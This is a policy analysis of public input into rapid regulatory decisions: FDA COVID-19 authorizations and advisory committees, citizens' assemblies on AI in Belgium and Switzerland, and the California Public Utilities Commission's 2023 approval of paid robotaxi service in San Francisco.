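The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) described the December meeting as rushed. POGO's *Hearing Without Listening* notes that the agenda allotted 125 minutes for discussion and voting, less than five and a half minutes for each of the 23 members on the roster. Most of the day went to presentations that generally repeated what members had already read. Arnold Monto, the acting chair, repeatedly cut questions short. He told one member who tried to ask the second part of a question that he would have to go to the back of the queue.

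The main disagreement was about 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom there was little data. Some members wanted to leave them out of the authorization, while others thought the benefits would outweigh any theoretical risk. H. Cody Meissner, a pediatrician, asked whether the committee could reword the question if it failed to pass, but Gruber recommended voting on it as written. Toubman suggested limiting the authorization to health workers and nursing home residents, who would get the first doses anyway. That idea did not gain support, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet.

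Members of these committees customarily explain their votes. Monto had promised them the chance, but Oakes (2020) reported in *Pfizer COVID vax gets thumbs up from FDA's VRBPAC* that he closed the meeting right after the vote and some brief thanks. The trade publication BioCentury called the meeting "shambolic" in *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine endorsed at shambolic advisory committee meeting* (2020) and complained that the public never learned why four experts had voted no, though one of them, Archana Chatterjee, had said before the vote that the data on teenagers were thin. Monto adjourned at 5:35 p.m., and the meeting was scheduled to run until 6, so there was time for each of the 22 voters to speak for a minute.

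The FDA told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that its advisory committee had thoroughly reviewed the issues over nine hours, including time for robust public discussion. POGO thought the outcome seemed all but preordained. Two days before the meeting, Trump had said authorization was only days away. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said his staff had already filled out the legal paperwork regardless of the decision, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. Preparing the forms was sensible when thousands of people were dying every day, and it doesn't show that officials would have ignored a negative vote. Because the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, almost any panel would have supported some kind of authorization. The open question was who should be allowed to receive it, and the committee didn't get a separate vote on that.

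POGO also noted that Pfizer had paid Monto a $3,500 consulting fee in 2018, and that some of the most outspoken members from October were absent in December. But Toubman, perhaps the most persistent critic, attended both meetings, as did two of the four who voted no.

The same committee later changed a decision in a day. On September 17, 2021, it voted 16 to 2 against authorizing Pfizer booster shots for everyone aged 16 and older. Officials wrote a narrower question during the meeting, and members unanimously supported boosters for people who were over 65 or at high risk of severe disease. Five days later the FDA authorized boosters for those groups and for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. Outside experts, rather than public speakers, brought about this change, but they did so in public and with almost no delay.

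### Did openness build trust?

On the morning of the December meeting, Hahn said that transparency and dialogue were critical to building public confidence in the vaccines. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued in October that the time saved by authorizing a vaccine before its trial finished would not be worth the loss of confidence. Toubman agreed, saying that the word "emergency" alone would make people think officials had skipped something.

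Public confidence was low at the time of the October meeting. One speaker cited a poll in which 78% of Americans worried that politics was driving the approval process more than science. Another poll, by the Pew Research Center, found that the share who would definitely get a vaccine had fallen from 42% in May to 21% in September.

Willingness to be vaccinated then recovered. In Pew's surveys, the share who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated rose from 51% in September to 60% in late November. In Gallup's, the share willing rose from 50% in late September to 58% in late October and 63% in November. It was 65% around the new year, after the December meeting.

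Most of this rise probably had other causes. In November Pfizer and Moderna announced that their vaccines were more than 90% effective, and the election removed one reason to suspect a political deadline. Gallup's first increase came before those events and close to the October guidance and meeting. That timing fits the FDA's claim but is weak evidence for it. A better test would have compared people who followed the meetings with similar people who didn't. Wolfe's prediction looks wrong at least for the first months, since willingness rose while the FDA was using the faster route.

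### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA had been much less careful in the spring. On March 28, 2020, it authorized hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, for some patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine, and the evidence was mostly laboratory results and small, poorly controlled studies. The agency did not hold an advisory meeting. It revoked the authorization on June 15. By then a large randomized trial had found no benefit, and the FDA was concerned about serious heart problems in patients taking the drugs.

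The quality of the evidence mattered more than the advisory meetings in making the hydroxychloroquine case different from the vaccines. The FDA had data from a trial of more than 43,000 people when it considered Pfizer's vaccine and nothing comparable for hydroxychloroquine. Although a meeting could not have produced that evidence, it could have made the lack of it obvious, and officials might have hesitated to authorize the drugs in front of a skeptical panel.

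A hearing could also have represented people other than COVID-19 patients. Many people with lupus or rheumatoid arthritis take hydroxychloroquine regularly, and in March some of them were struggling to fill their prescriptions because demand had surged. The surge began before the authorization, so the FDA did not cause it. But the decision still affected these patients, and the FDA could have heard from them in a single afternoon.

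### Correcting an authorization

The FDA can revise or revoke an authorization if the product no longer meets the legal criteria or if protecting public health otherwise requires it. The agency also sets conditions, such as requiring Pfizer to report serious side effects. It expected the company to keep collecting trial data, while federal health agencies monitored vaccinated people. In November 2020, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn promised to publish the scientific reviews behind authorizations and revocations where the law allowed, as Oakes (2020) reported in *FDA commits to data transparency in COVID EUAs*.

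Regulators corrected their decision on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in stages. The FDA authorized it in February 2021, a day after its advisory committee voted unanimously in favor. In April, federal officials recommended a pause after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning, after public meetings of a separate committee that advises on vaccine use. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take another one, and in 2023 it revoked the authorization at the company's request.

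Longer follow-up of the original trial would probably not have revealed the problem. Amanda Cohn, an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had said at the October meeting that tracking 30,000 participants for a few more months would not reveal very rare side effects, so careful monitoring after authorization was essential. Her reasoning strongly supports acting early and watching closely, provided the product's use can be stopped when a problem appears.

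The FDA's emergency authorization of Pfizer's vaccine was more open to public scrutiny than its full approval. The FDA licensed the vaccine on August 23, 2021, about eight months after authorizing it, and with much more data. It had held a public advisory meeting before the authorization, but it did not hold one before licensing because it considered the application straightforward.

### Advisory committees since 2025

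The FDA has always been free to hold fewer of these meetings, and recently it has. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, the head of the FDA's drug center said in September 2025 that he wanted to get away from panels on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a tremendous amount of work for companies and the agency. Advisory meetings on drugs stopped for nine months and resumed on April 30, 2026. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* describes the return as limited. Another committee has since voted on treatments for melanoma and Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

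The FDA has also disagreed with its advisers more often. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites an investment bank's count that the agency went against the committee after three of seven meetings that year. From 2020 to 2024 it had done so 16% of the time. Seven meetings are too few to prove much, since at the old rate three or more disagreements would occur by chance in about one out of eleven years with that many meetings.

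Changes in committee membership may matter more. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports that, according to three officials, the White House must now approve new members, a job career staff used to do. In April 2025 the FDA said it would remove industry employees from the committees where the law allowed and give patients and caregivers a larger role. That could make the panels more representative, but only if the agency holds meetings.

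The FDA has replaced some of them with "expert panels" on subjects its leaders choose. Regulatory Focus, a trade publication, reports that the scholars Daval and Kesselheim have questioned whether this is legal, because federal law sets rules for outside groups that advise the government.

Emergency authorizations have continued to change without much public discussion. In August 2025 the government ended the remaining authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines and approved new versions mainly for people over 65 or at higher risk. Children under five could no longer get Pfizer's vaccine. The FDA had not asked its vaccines committee to vote on these restrictions. The same month, the health secretary allowed emergency authorization of animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a flesh-eating parasite.

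### How far the comparison with AI goes

The October guidance is the easiest part of the 2020 process to copy. A regulator can publish what evidence it will require before a company applies, even if the decision must be quick. Because the White House hasn't published its AI framework, outsiders can't argue in advance about its standards.

The legal test for emergency authorization is harder to apply to AI releases. It requires a declared emergency and the lack of an adequate alternative, and few releases would qualify because people can usually keep using the previous model.

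Medical products also have a defined use. The committee considered two doses of one vaccine for people aged 16 and older, and could ask whether the benefits outweighed the risks for that group. That question has no single answer for a general-purpose model, which may help programmers and harm lonely teenagers. A tool that reads mammograms or a robotaxi service in one city is much closer to a vaccine in this respect, because a panel can identify who would be affected and decide what counts as success.

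Pfizer's trial also randomly assigned people to receive the vaccine or a placebo. Tests of an AI model before release, by contrast, mostly measure what it can do and reveal much less about what will happen when millions of people use it. A developer or agency could run a randomized trial of a narrow tool, for example by introducing it in some benefits offices and not others. As with the vaccine, the trial would have to happen before everyone got access.

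Under the emergency law, the FDA must arrange, where practicable, for people offered an authorized product to learn about its risks and their option to refuse it. People affected by AI often lack that option. A tenant can't easily opt out when a landlord installs facial recognition, and neither can someone who receives a fraudulent message written by a model. Public scrutiny before a deployment matters more when individuals can't refuse it afterwards.

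Finally, the FDA could accept two months of follow-up partly because it could act on what it learned later. When it revokes an authorization, clinics stop giving the product, though people who have already taken it may still suffer side effects. A regulator cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already public. Provisional approval would therefore offer little protection, so the regulator should demand stronger evidence before the weights are released.

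## Can a citizens' assembly work to a deadline?

The FDA could convene its vaccine advisers at 20 days' notice because the committee already existed. Governments usually create a citizens' assembly from scratch for each question, and setting it up takes most of the time. The participants may need only a few days.

### Where the months go

A government or other sponsor first commissions the assembly by choosing a question, a budget and an organizer. The organizer recruits participants by lottery, prepares reading material and books speakers. Participants then learn about the issue, discuss it and agree on recommendations, and the sponsor responds to those recommendations.

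The OECD collected 289 examples of citizen participation from 1986 to 2019 for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. In one chapter, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report how long the middle stages took.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Recruitment by two-stage lottery | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Preparing materials and agendas | At least 5 weeks in 98% of cases, 12 or more in 48% |
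| Learning, deliberation and recommendations | 3.7 full days of meetings, spread over 6.6 weeks |

Recruitment and preparation can overlap, but an assembly with 12 weeks of preparation and an average meeting schedule would still take more than four months, including fewer than four days of meetings. Commissioning the assembly and getting an official response would take additional time.

These averages combine very different events. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* reserves the name "citizens' assembly" for the largest and longest kind of event. A citizens' jury follows the same steps with fewer people and less time, and a citizens' council is smaller still. The average costs come from Česnulaitytė's chapter *Key trends*, which has a single figure for both kinds of jury.

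| Type | Participants | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | €1.8 million |
| Citizens' jury, spread out | 35 | 4.1 | 7 weeks | €67,000 |
| Citizens' jury, consecutive days | 30 | 3.4 | Under a week | €67,000 |
| Citizens' council | 15 | 1.7 | 1 week | €13,000 |

An assembly costs about €20,000 per participant and a jury about €2,000. The assembly figures rest on at most six cases, most about constitutions or electoral systems, so they are weak evidence of what a decision on one AI system would need. Many events that organizers call assemblies are closer to juries.

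The easiest way to save time is to hold a jury on consecutive days, which cuts seven weeks to less than one. But organizers use the gaps between meetings to find experts the participants have asked for, and people with jobs may find it easier to give up two weekends than four weekdays.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also reproduce a checklist of issues that don't suit public deliberation, from the Kettering Foundation, a US research organization. It includes issues that require an immediate response and those that need only a yes or no. By these criteria, a company shouldn't ask a panel whether to release a model next week. It could still ask, well before the next model is ready, under what conditions it should release models of that kind.

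### Drawing lots

Most organizers use a two-stage lottery. They first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people. Those interested reply with details such as their age, sex, education and where they live. The organizers then draw the participants from these volunteers so that the final group resembles the population.

Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of a city but 30% of the volunteers. To match the city's population, the organizers of a 50-person panel would draw 10 members from this group, so each older volunteer would have a lower chance of selection than a younger one. Organizers have to match the population on several characteristics at once, usually with software that adjusts each volunteer's odds.

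Belgium's foreign ministry recruited a panel on AI this way in 2024, according to *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), a report from Belgium's EU presidency. The ministry sent 16,200 letters on January 9, and 1,170 people volunteered. On January 29 the organizers drew 60 of them. Half of the letters went to poorer people, who are less likely to reply. The organizers also paid each participant €320, arranged childcare and telephoned everyone they had drawn, and only three people dropped out.

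The whole lottery took 20 days, so recruitment doesn't have to take two months. The panel was still slightly unbalanced. People with higher education made up 47% against a target of 41%, and those with no more than primary education made up 3% against a target of 7%.

A lottery also can't correct for differences that nobody measures. In Switzerland, organizers of another AI assembly wrote to 7,000 people and found 177 (about 2.5%) who were willing to give up four days. The volunteers were better educated than people who only answered the accompanying survey, and fewer were on the political right. The final draw corrected much of this. But the organizers thought the technical subject had discouraged some people who felt unfamiliar with AI from replying, and weighting the volunteers can't make up for their absence.

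### The Swiss assembly

The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, was the Swiss organizer and worked with the University of Geneva. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers both the survey and the assembly, which brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland.

Of the survey's 734 respondents, 87% had already used an AI tool. Respondents were fairly evenly split between positive, neutral and negative views of AI's effect on society. About 57% trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies. Seventy percent wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly.

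The assembly met on November 1, 2, 15 and 16, 2025. On the first day, participants agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the center, and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. Two weeks later, they cut these to five issues, wrote objectives for each, drafted proposals and settled disagreements by vote. Staff edited the text on a large screen while the participants watched.

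The 20 proposals included a new federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. Participants also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work. The proposals are detailed enough for a government to accept or reject one by one.

The EPFL AI Center and a private foundation paid for the assembly described in the center's report, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The organizers call the results a "compass" for policymakers and civil society. No government had to respond to them, and the report names no authority that had agreed to. The participants did good work under good conditions, but it wasn't connected to any decision.

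The organizer may also have influenced the participants. Salathé spoke on both days of the first weekend, and one of the proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as one of the examples. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 and finished with a more favorable view of AI than they started with. They were well placed to judge whether the speakers treated them fairly, but would have had more trouble noticing if the speakers left out an argument.

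Participants went from introductions to approved proposals in 16 days, which is encouraging for anyone with a deadline. The organizers published the report the following February, but a minister could have had the proposals on the last evening.

### Belgium's panel and the AI Act

The Belgian panel did have government backing. In the first half of 2024, Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The panel's 60 participants met on three weekends in February, March and April and presented their conclusions on May 25, four and a half months after the letters went out.

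By then it was too late to change the most relevant law, the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had reached a deal on December 9, 2023, a month before the ministry sent its invitations, and the Council gave its final approval four days before the presentation. The participants were stricter than the Act on two points. They considered deepfakes a serious danger, while the Act treats them as a limited risk, and they wanted a human involved in every decision made with AI.

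The organizers asked for a general vision instead of recommendations because AI was changing so quickly that detailed advice might soon be obsolete. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the meetings, describes the nine resulting messages as a general direction to follow. Being so general probably kept the messages relevant for longer. It also made them easy to praise but hard to adopt, because almost any policy is compatible with a message such as "help people without replacing them".

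The participants approved all nine messages almost unanimously. It is much less clear what the authorities adopted. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, the prime minister promised in a video to take the panel's message into account and invited the participants to meet him. A senior European Commission official said the report would be useful to the next Commission. The ministry hoped it would also influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which national leaders adopted a month later. None of these replies committed anyone to a particular measure.

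Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much harsher. They observed the meetings and concluded that the panel mainly served to build support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. The organizers also worried that participants had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed their choice of speakers for the last session to restore the balance.

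That intervention makes the panel's change of opinion hard to interpret. On a five-point scale, participants' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their belief that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or may have heard from too few people who shared them.

The panel suggested a tax on robots to pay for training, called monopolies in AI a danger to democracy and objected to the AI Act's treatment of deepfakes, so Petit and Oleart go too far when they describe its results as largely in line with existing policy. They are more convincing when they argue that the organizers never meant the results to serve a particular policy decision. The negotiators had already finished their work on the AI Act, so the participants' objections could no longer affect the negotiations.

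### Deliberation in days

A much faster experiment took place in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2020, when the British government was about to test a contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, the Ada Lovelace Institute and three partners recruited 28 people from varied backgrounds to discuss when such technology would be acceptable. The discussions, called the Lockdown Debate, took just over nine hours in seven online workshops over three weeks, according to the institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020).

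The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020) explains the four conditions that participants set. They wanted the government to publish evidence that the app worked, let independent reviewers assess it, set clear limits on the use of data, and protect vulnerable groups. They also asked practical questions, such as what people without smartphones would do and what someone should do after receiving an alert.

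The timing was better than Belgium's, because the government still hadn't decided whether to go ahead with the app when the workshops ended. On June 18 it replaced its own design, which stored data centrally, with one based on technology from Apple and Google. The new design solved a technical problem with iPhones, and there is no sign that the 28 participants influenced the choice. The institute published its full findings in August, as the government began its next trial.

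The project's four organizers, Traverse, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Involve and Bang the Table, hoped to produce evidence in time to inform the app's design. They worked quickly enough, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Rapid, online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* makes clear that neither the government nor the health service had commissioned the project. Officials were therefore free to ignore the evidence.

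The format was at least repeatable. The institute later ran two online juries on data-driven responses to the pandemic, each with 25 people and ten hours of discussion, according to the *Weekly Update* of the Bingham Centre, a partner in the project that studies the rule of law.

Nine or ten hours is far less than the four full days in person that the OECD advises for developing informed recommendations. Shorter deliberation may also lead to less specific proposals. The Lockdown Debate produced sensible conditions that would apply to almost any public health app, while the Swiss participants, who had four days, wrote proposals about particular institutions and taxes. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups had different questions and organizers. A longer debate might have asked people to choose between the two app designs, since central storage gave epidemiologists more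 data but protected privacy somewhat less.

A short process can have a clear effect when the question is narrow and the sponsor is ready to act. In 2018 health authorities in the Forest of Dean, a rural district in England, asked a citizens' jury where to build a new community hospital. The jurors met on consecutive days and recommended the town of Cinderford, and the authorities accepted. The authorities had already decided to replace two older hospitals with one, despite opposition from many residents, so the jury influenced the location but not the closures.

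A deployment decision could work the same way. A city might let a jury choose which neighborhoods a robotaxi company should serve first, or which errors a benefits system should avoid even if that means making others. But if residents mainly object to having the system at all, they will see a quick jury on the details as rubber-stamping, with some reason.

### Panels that already exist

A standing panel avoids the delay of recruiting new people for every question. Toronto's planning department set one up in 2015. Česnulaitytė describes how 28 randomly selected residents trained for four days and then met for 11 full days over two years, advising the city on planning and transport. A new group replaced them in 2017.

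When a question came up, the city had already recruited its panel, and the members understood the basics of planning. Officials still had to prepare material on each project. The panel also met only about every two months on average, so a panel on AI would need a way to call extra meetings at short notice.

In a better-known arrangement, the parliament of East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking community, voted unanimously in 2019 to create a permanent citizens' council. The council's 24 members serve for 18 months. They choose subjects, convene separate panels to discuss them and monitor what politicians do with the results. The parliament has to debate each panel's recommendations and give reasons when it rejects one. The OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (2021) lists this combination of a permanent body and one-off panels first among its options.

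East Belgium's council wouldn't necessarily be fast, because every new panel needs its own lottery and preparation. Its main strength is that politicians can't quietly forget the recommendations. Toronto's panel was better suited to speed. A standing panel on AI would need both features: trained members who can meet within days and a sponsor who has promised in advance to answer by a certain date. Under the OECD's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, sponsors should commit publicly to responding "in a timely manner", which is too vague for a decision due within days.

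Permanent arrangements are becoming more common. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* counted 41 in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, most of them local or regional. There have also been several calls for a national body on AI.

In 2026 a University of Edinburgh report recommended that the British government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The proposal came from a one-day meeting of 99 interested people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public, which was not itself a citizens' assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for the assembly to be properly funded and to have a continuing role in decisions. It doesn't specify how quickly the assembly would work or what the government would have to do with its advice, and those details would determine whether the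 assembly could influence a deployment.

An Irish parliamentary committee has asked twice for a citizens' assembly on AI. The request was one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and the committee repeated it in a second report on June 9, 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), James Geoghegan, the committee's vice chair and a member of one of the governing parties, says he wants the assembly to consider how AI will change education, health care and employment.

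Ireland has had unusually good experience with citizens' assemblies. Its 2016–2018 assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum. But that assembly had a broad question and plenty of time. An Irish assembly on AI could help write the rules for later deployments. A separate, smaller panel would be more useful when a particular system is waiting for approval.

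A company could also set up a standing panel, probably faster than a government could. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, which published the piece, and the author of much of the OECD's work on this subject. She welcomed the AI companies' experiments with public input but objected that the companies still choose the questions and aren't bound by the answers. An independent organizer with the right to put questions on the agenda would address the first part of her objection.

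### Would everyone else accept the result?

Only a few dozen people take part in a typical mini-public, so its value to a government depends partly on what everyone else thinks of it. *Scaling Up?*, a survey experiment by Germann, Marien and Muradova, found that involving a mini-public can make a decision seem more legitimate to people who didn't take part. Goldberg (2020), cited by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, suggests that outsiders think better of a mini-public when it is as representative and inclusive as possible. This is a reason not to save time by recruiting whoever is available.

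The benefit can turn into a loss if the government ignores the advice. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Van Dijk and Lefevere tested this with about 3,100 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by elected politicians alone, a mini-public raised political support when the government fully adopted its recommendations and lowered it when the government did not adopt them.

People in such experiments respond to short descriptions, and they may react differently to a real decision that affects them. Still, the finding should worry anyone planning a hurried consultation. If the recommendations arrive a week after the launch, the public may reasonably conclude that the sponsor ignored them. A sponsor who can't wait for a panel's advice would do better not to convene one, or to tell everyone at the start that the advice will apply to the next decision.

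It is hard to know how often governments ignore these recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found information on implementation for only 55 cases. In 76% of those cases, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they carried out none. Organizers are more likely to track successes, so the true record is probably worse.

Petit and Oleart discuss a deeper objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She argues that participants change their minds because of evidence and arguments that the rest of the population hasn't heard, so asking everyone else to accept the result means asking them to defer blindly to strangers.

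This objection is less serious if the panel only advises, because elected or accountable officials still make the decision. Publishing the speakers' evidence and the panel's reasons also helps other people judge the advice. But they need time to read and argue about it, and a ten-day process allows very little. A rapid panel therefore has a weaker claim to speak for the public than a long assembly that newspapers and politicians have debated for months.

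### When few people are affected

A panel that resembles the whole population may not include the people a system will affect most. Suppose a new tool will be used on 1% of a city's residents, such as families that child-welfare officials are investigating. If these residents volunteer at the same rate as everyone else, a random panel of 40 has about a 67% chance of including none of them. Even a citizens' assembly of 90 has about a 40% chance.

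The other participants may still care about these families. The Lockdown Debate's participants, for example, made protecting vulnerable people one of their four conditions. But sympathetic participants still lack the knowledge that comes from having been investigated, and one affected person in a room of 40 may not want to talk about it.

Organizers can recruit extra people from a particular group. The Belgian organizers reserved a third of their places for people aged 16 to 25. OECD guidance allows organizers to send extra invitations to some groups so that enough of them reply. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė are more cautious about giving a group more seats than its share of the population, which they think can distort the discussion. They reason that mini-publics usually deal with issues that affect everyone. However, many uses of AI affect only some people.

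For a narrow system, it makes more sense to hold the lottery among the people the system affects. Yarra Valley Water, a public utility in Australia, did something similar in 2017 to get advice on its five-year plan. It emailed 240,000 of its customers, wrote to another 5,000 addresses to reach people without internet access, and drew a jury of 35, balanced by gender, age, location and whether they owned or rented their homes. A benefits office or school district also has a list of the people it serves and could recruit from it quickly, if privacy rules allow.

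Such a panel would leave out others with a legitimate interest. Parents under investigation would know best how a child-welfare tool treats families, but the children it is meant to protect also need someone to represent them, and taxpayers pay for mistakes in either direction. A general panel could instead hear testimony from affected people, as it does from experts, or reserve perhaps half of its seats for them. Reserved seats would give them votes, which matter more when the rest of the population would gain from a system that harms a few.

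The problem is smaller for a frontier model because nearly everyone may feel its effects, so a lottery of the general population is a reasonable place to start. It would still miss people in other countries, who may use the model or be harmed by its misuse but are not on any list the organizers can draw from.

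## What happened when specific AI deployments were put to the public?

Most citizens' assemblies on AI have advised on general principles. A few public bodies have instead heard from the public about one system shortly before deciding whether to allow it. The fullest record comes from San Francisco, where two robotaxi companies made similar requests and faced nearly the same objections, but had very different results afterwards.

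### The request for paid rides

In December 2022 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to let them charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Both could already offer free driverless rides citywide, day and night. Cruise could also charge for them, but only in part of the city and between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

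In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid passenger service. Under rules the CPUC wrote in 2020, a company that wants to offer robotaxi service needs a DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. It applies by "advice letter", a quick procedure meant for uncontroversial requests. Anyone can protest within 20 days, but not purely on policy grounds or to reopen a question the CPUC has already settled.

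San Francisco's transport and disability agencies protested anyway. CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) summarizes their evidence. Between late May and December 2022, 911 callers reported 92 cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in the street, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars also blocked buses and ran over a fire hose. The city asked for limits rather than a ban. It wanted the CPUC to keep paid rides out of downtown and rush hour, let the fleets grow in steps, and publish performance data for 30 days before each expansion.

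The CPUC extended the 20-day protest period to about seven weeks. On May 11, 2023 it published draft approvals without any of the limits the city wanted, and it took comments on them until the end of the month. It scheduled the vote for June 29, then postponed it twice. 48 Hills' *CPUC delays decision on robotaxis in SF; drivers ask for loan repayment* (2023) reported that nobody seemed to know the reason for the July delay.

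The delay did produce new information. San Francisco's later request for a rehearing (2023) describes an August 7 meeting between commissioners, the companies and the city's emergency services. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said her staff had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars getting in their way, for example by blocking a fire station's exit. The city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in a year. Cruise disclosed for the first time that retrieving a stuck car in person took 14 minutes on average. Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

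Three days later the commissioners heard six and a half hours of public comment and approved both requests three to one. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, had asked her colleagues to wait until November 1 so the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. Mission Local (2023) noted that John Reynolds, who voted yes, had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021. His past job can't have reassured the people who had waited hours to speak, though he was legally free to vote because he had stayed out of such decisions for a year.

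### Who spoke

The CPUC counted 27 written comments in favor of the Cruise draft, one in favor with a condition and two expressing concern or opposition. At the hearing, however, hundreds of people spoke and opponents seemed to slightly outnumber supporters, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Verge.

Neither group was a fair sample of the city. The companies' allies came in matching yellow shirts. Two unions that had just signed labor agreements with Cruise, representing electricians and janitors, spoke in favor, while the Teamsters and many other unions were opposed. Organizations for blind people wrote in support because driverless cars could let their members travel alone. Other disabled people objected that the CPUC wasn't requiring any wheelchair-accessible cars. A random panel of San Franciscans would have been a better guide to what the city thought, but the vote didn't depend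 on local opinion.

### How the commission answered

The CPUC replied to the main objections in writing, and its *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application* (2023) uses much of the same wording as the Cruise document.

| Objection or request | The CPUC's answer |
|---|---|
| Limit the hours, areas and number of cars | The DMV has approved the whole city at all hours, and the 2020 rules don't require gradual growth |
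| Let cities regulate robotaxis | The CPUC has already considered local control and won't delegate its authority |
| Consider the reported incidents | They are concerning, but they are "anecdotes" and not robust enough to change the decision |
| Consider the city's estimate that the cars injure people more often than human drivers do | The estimate rests on too few miles and ignores how the crashes happened |
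| Settle the reporting of data first | A separate rulemaking will deal with that |
| Carry out an environmental review | It is too early, because the review needs data that the paid service will produce |

The CPUC was right about the injury estimate. Cruise had driven only about 790,000 miles in the period the city studied, and in three of the four crashes the city apparently relied on, another road user had struck the back of the Cruise car. But the limited mileage also weakened the CPUC's finding that Cruise had a good safety record. In the CPUC's press release, Reynolds conceded that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

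The CPUC's rejection of the city's evidence as anecdotal is harder to defend. The city relied on 911 calls and reports from its own workers because the CPUC didn't require companies to report blocked streets. The city had asked for that requirement, which would have produced better evidence, but the CPUC postponed it.

The commissioners who voted yes mostly justified their votes by saying that the companies had met the existing rules. San Francisco argued that the commissioners could have done more, since state law requires the CPUC to promote public safety and allows it to add conditions to a permit. If the 2020 rules prevented this, the city said, the commissioners should have changed them before voting.

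The city challenged Waymo's permit in court and lost in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that the judges would overturn such a decision only if no reasonable person could have reached it. They found it reasonable for the CPUC to focus on passengers and rely on the DMV for road safety. They also noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 rules. The court therefore allowed the CPUC to read its job narrowly but didn't require it to.

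San Francisco had warned about some of these problems in the 2020 proceeding, when few driverless cars were on the road and hardly any residents were paying attention. By the time residents had complaints, the CPUC had already decided most of the questions they cared about.

Still, the Los Angeles Times (2023) credited the objectors with winning a delay and an acknowledgment that their concerns were real. Commissioner Darcie Houck asked staff to report back in three months with options for limiting the number of cars. The approved Waymo document also opens with a reminder that the CPUC can suspend permits and that later rules will apply to existing ones. The summary of an earlier CPUC draft lacked this reminder, and the CPUC didn't say who or what prompted the addition.

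### Cruise after the vote

On August 11, the day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood. Another soon drove into wet concrete. On August 17 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger was injured. The DMV then asked Cruise, about a week after the vote, to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. This was in effect a fleet limit, which the CPUC had refused to impose.

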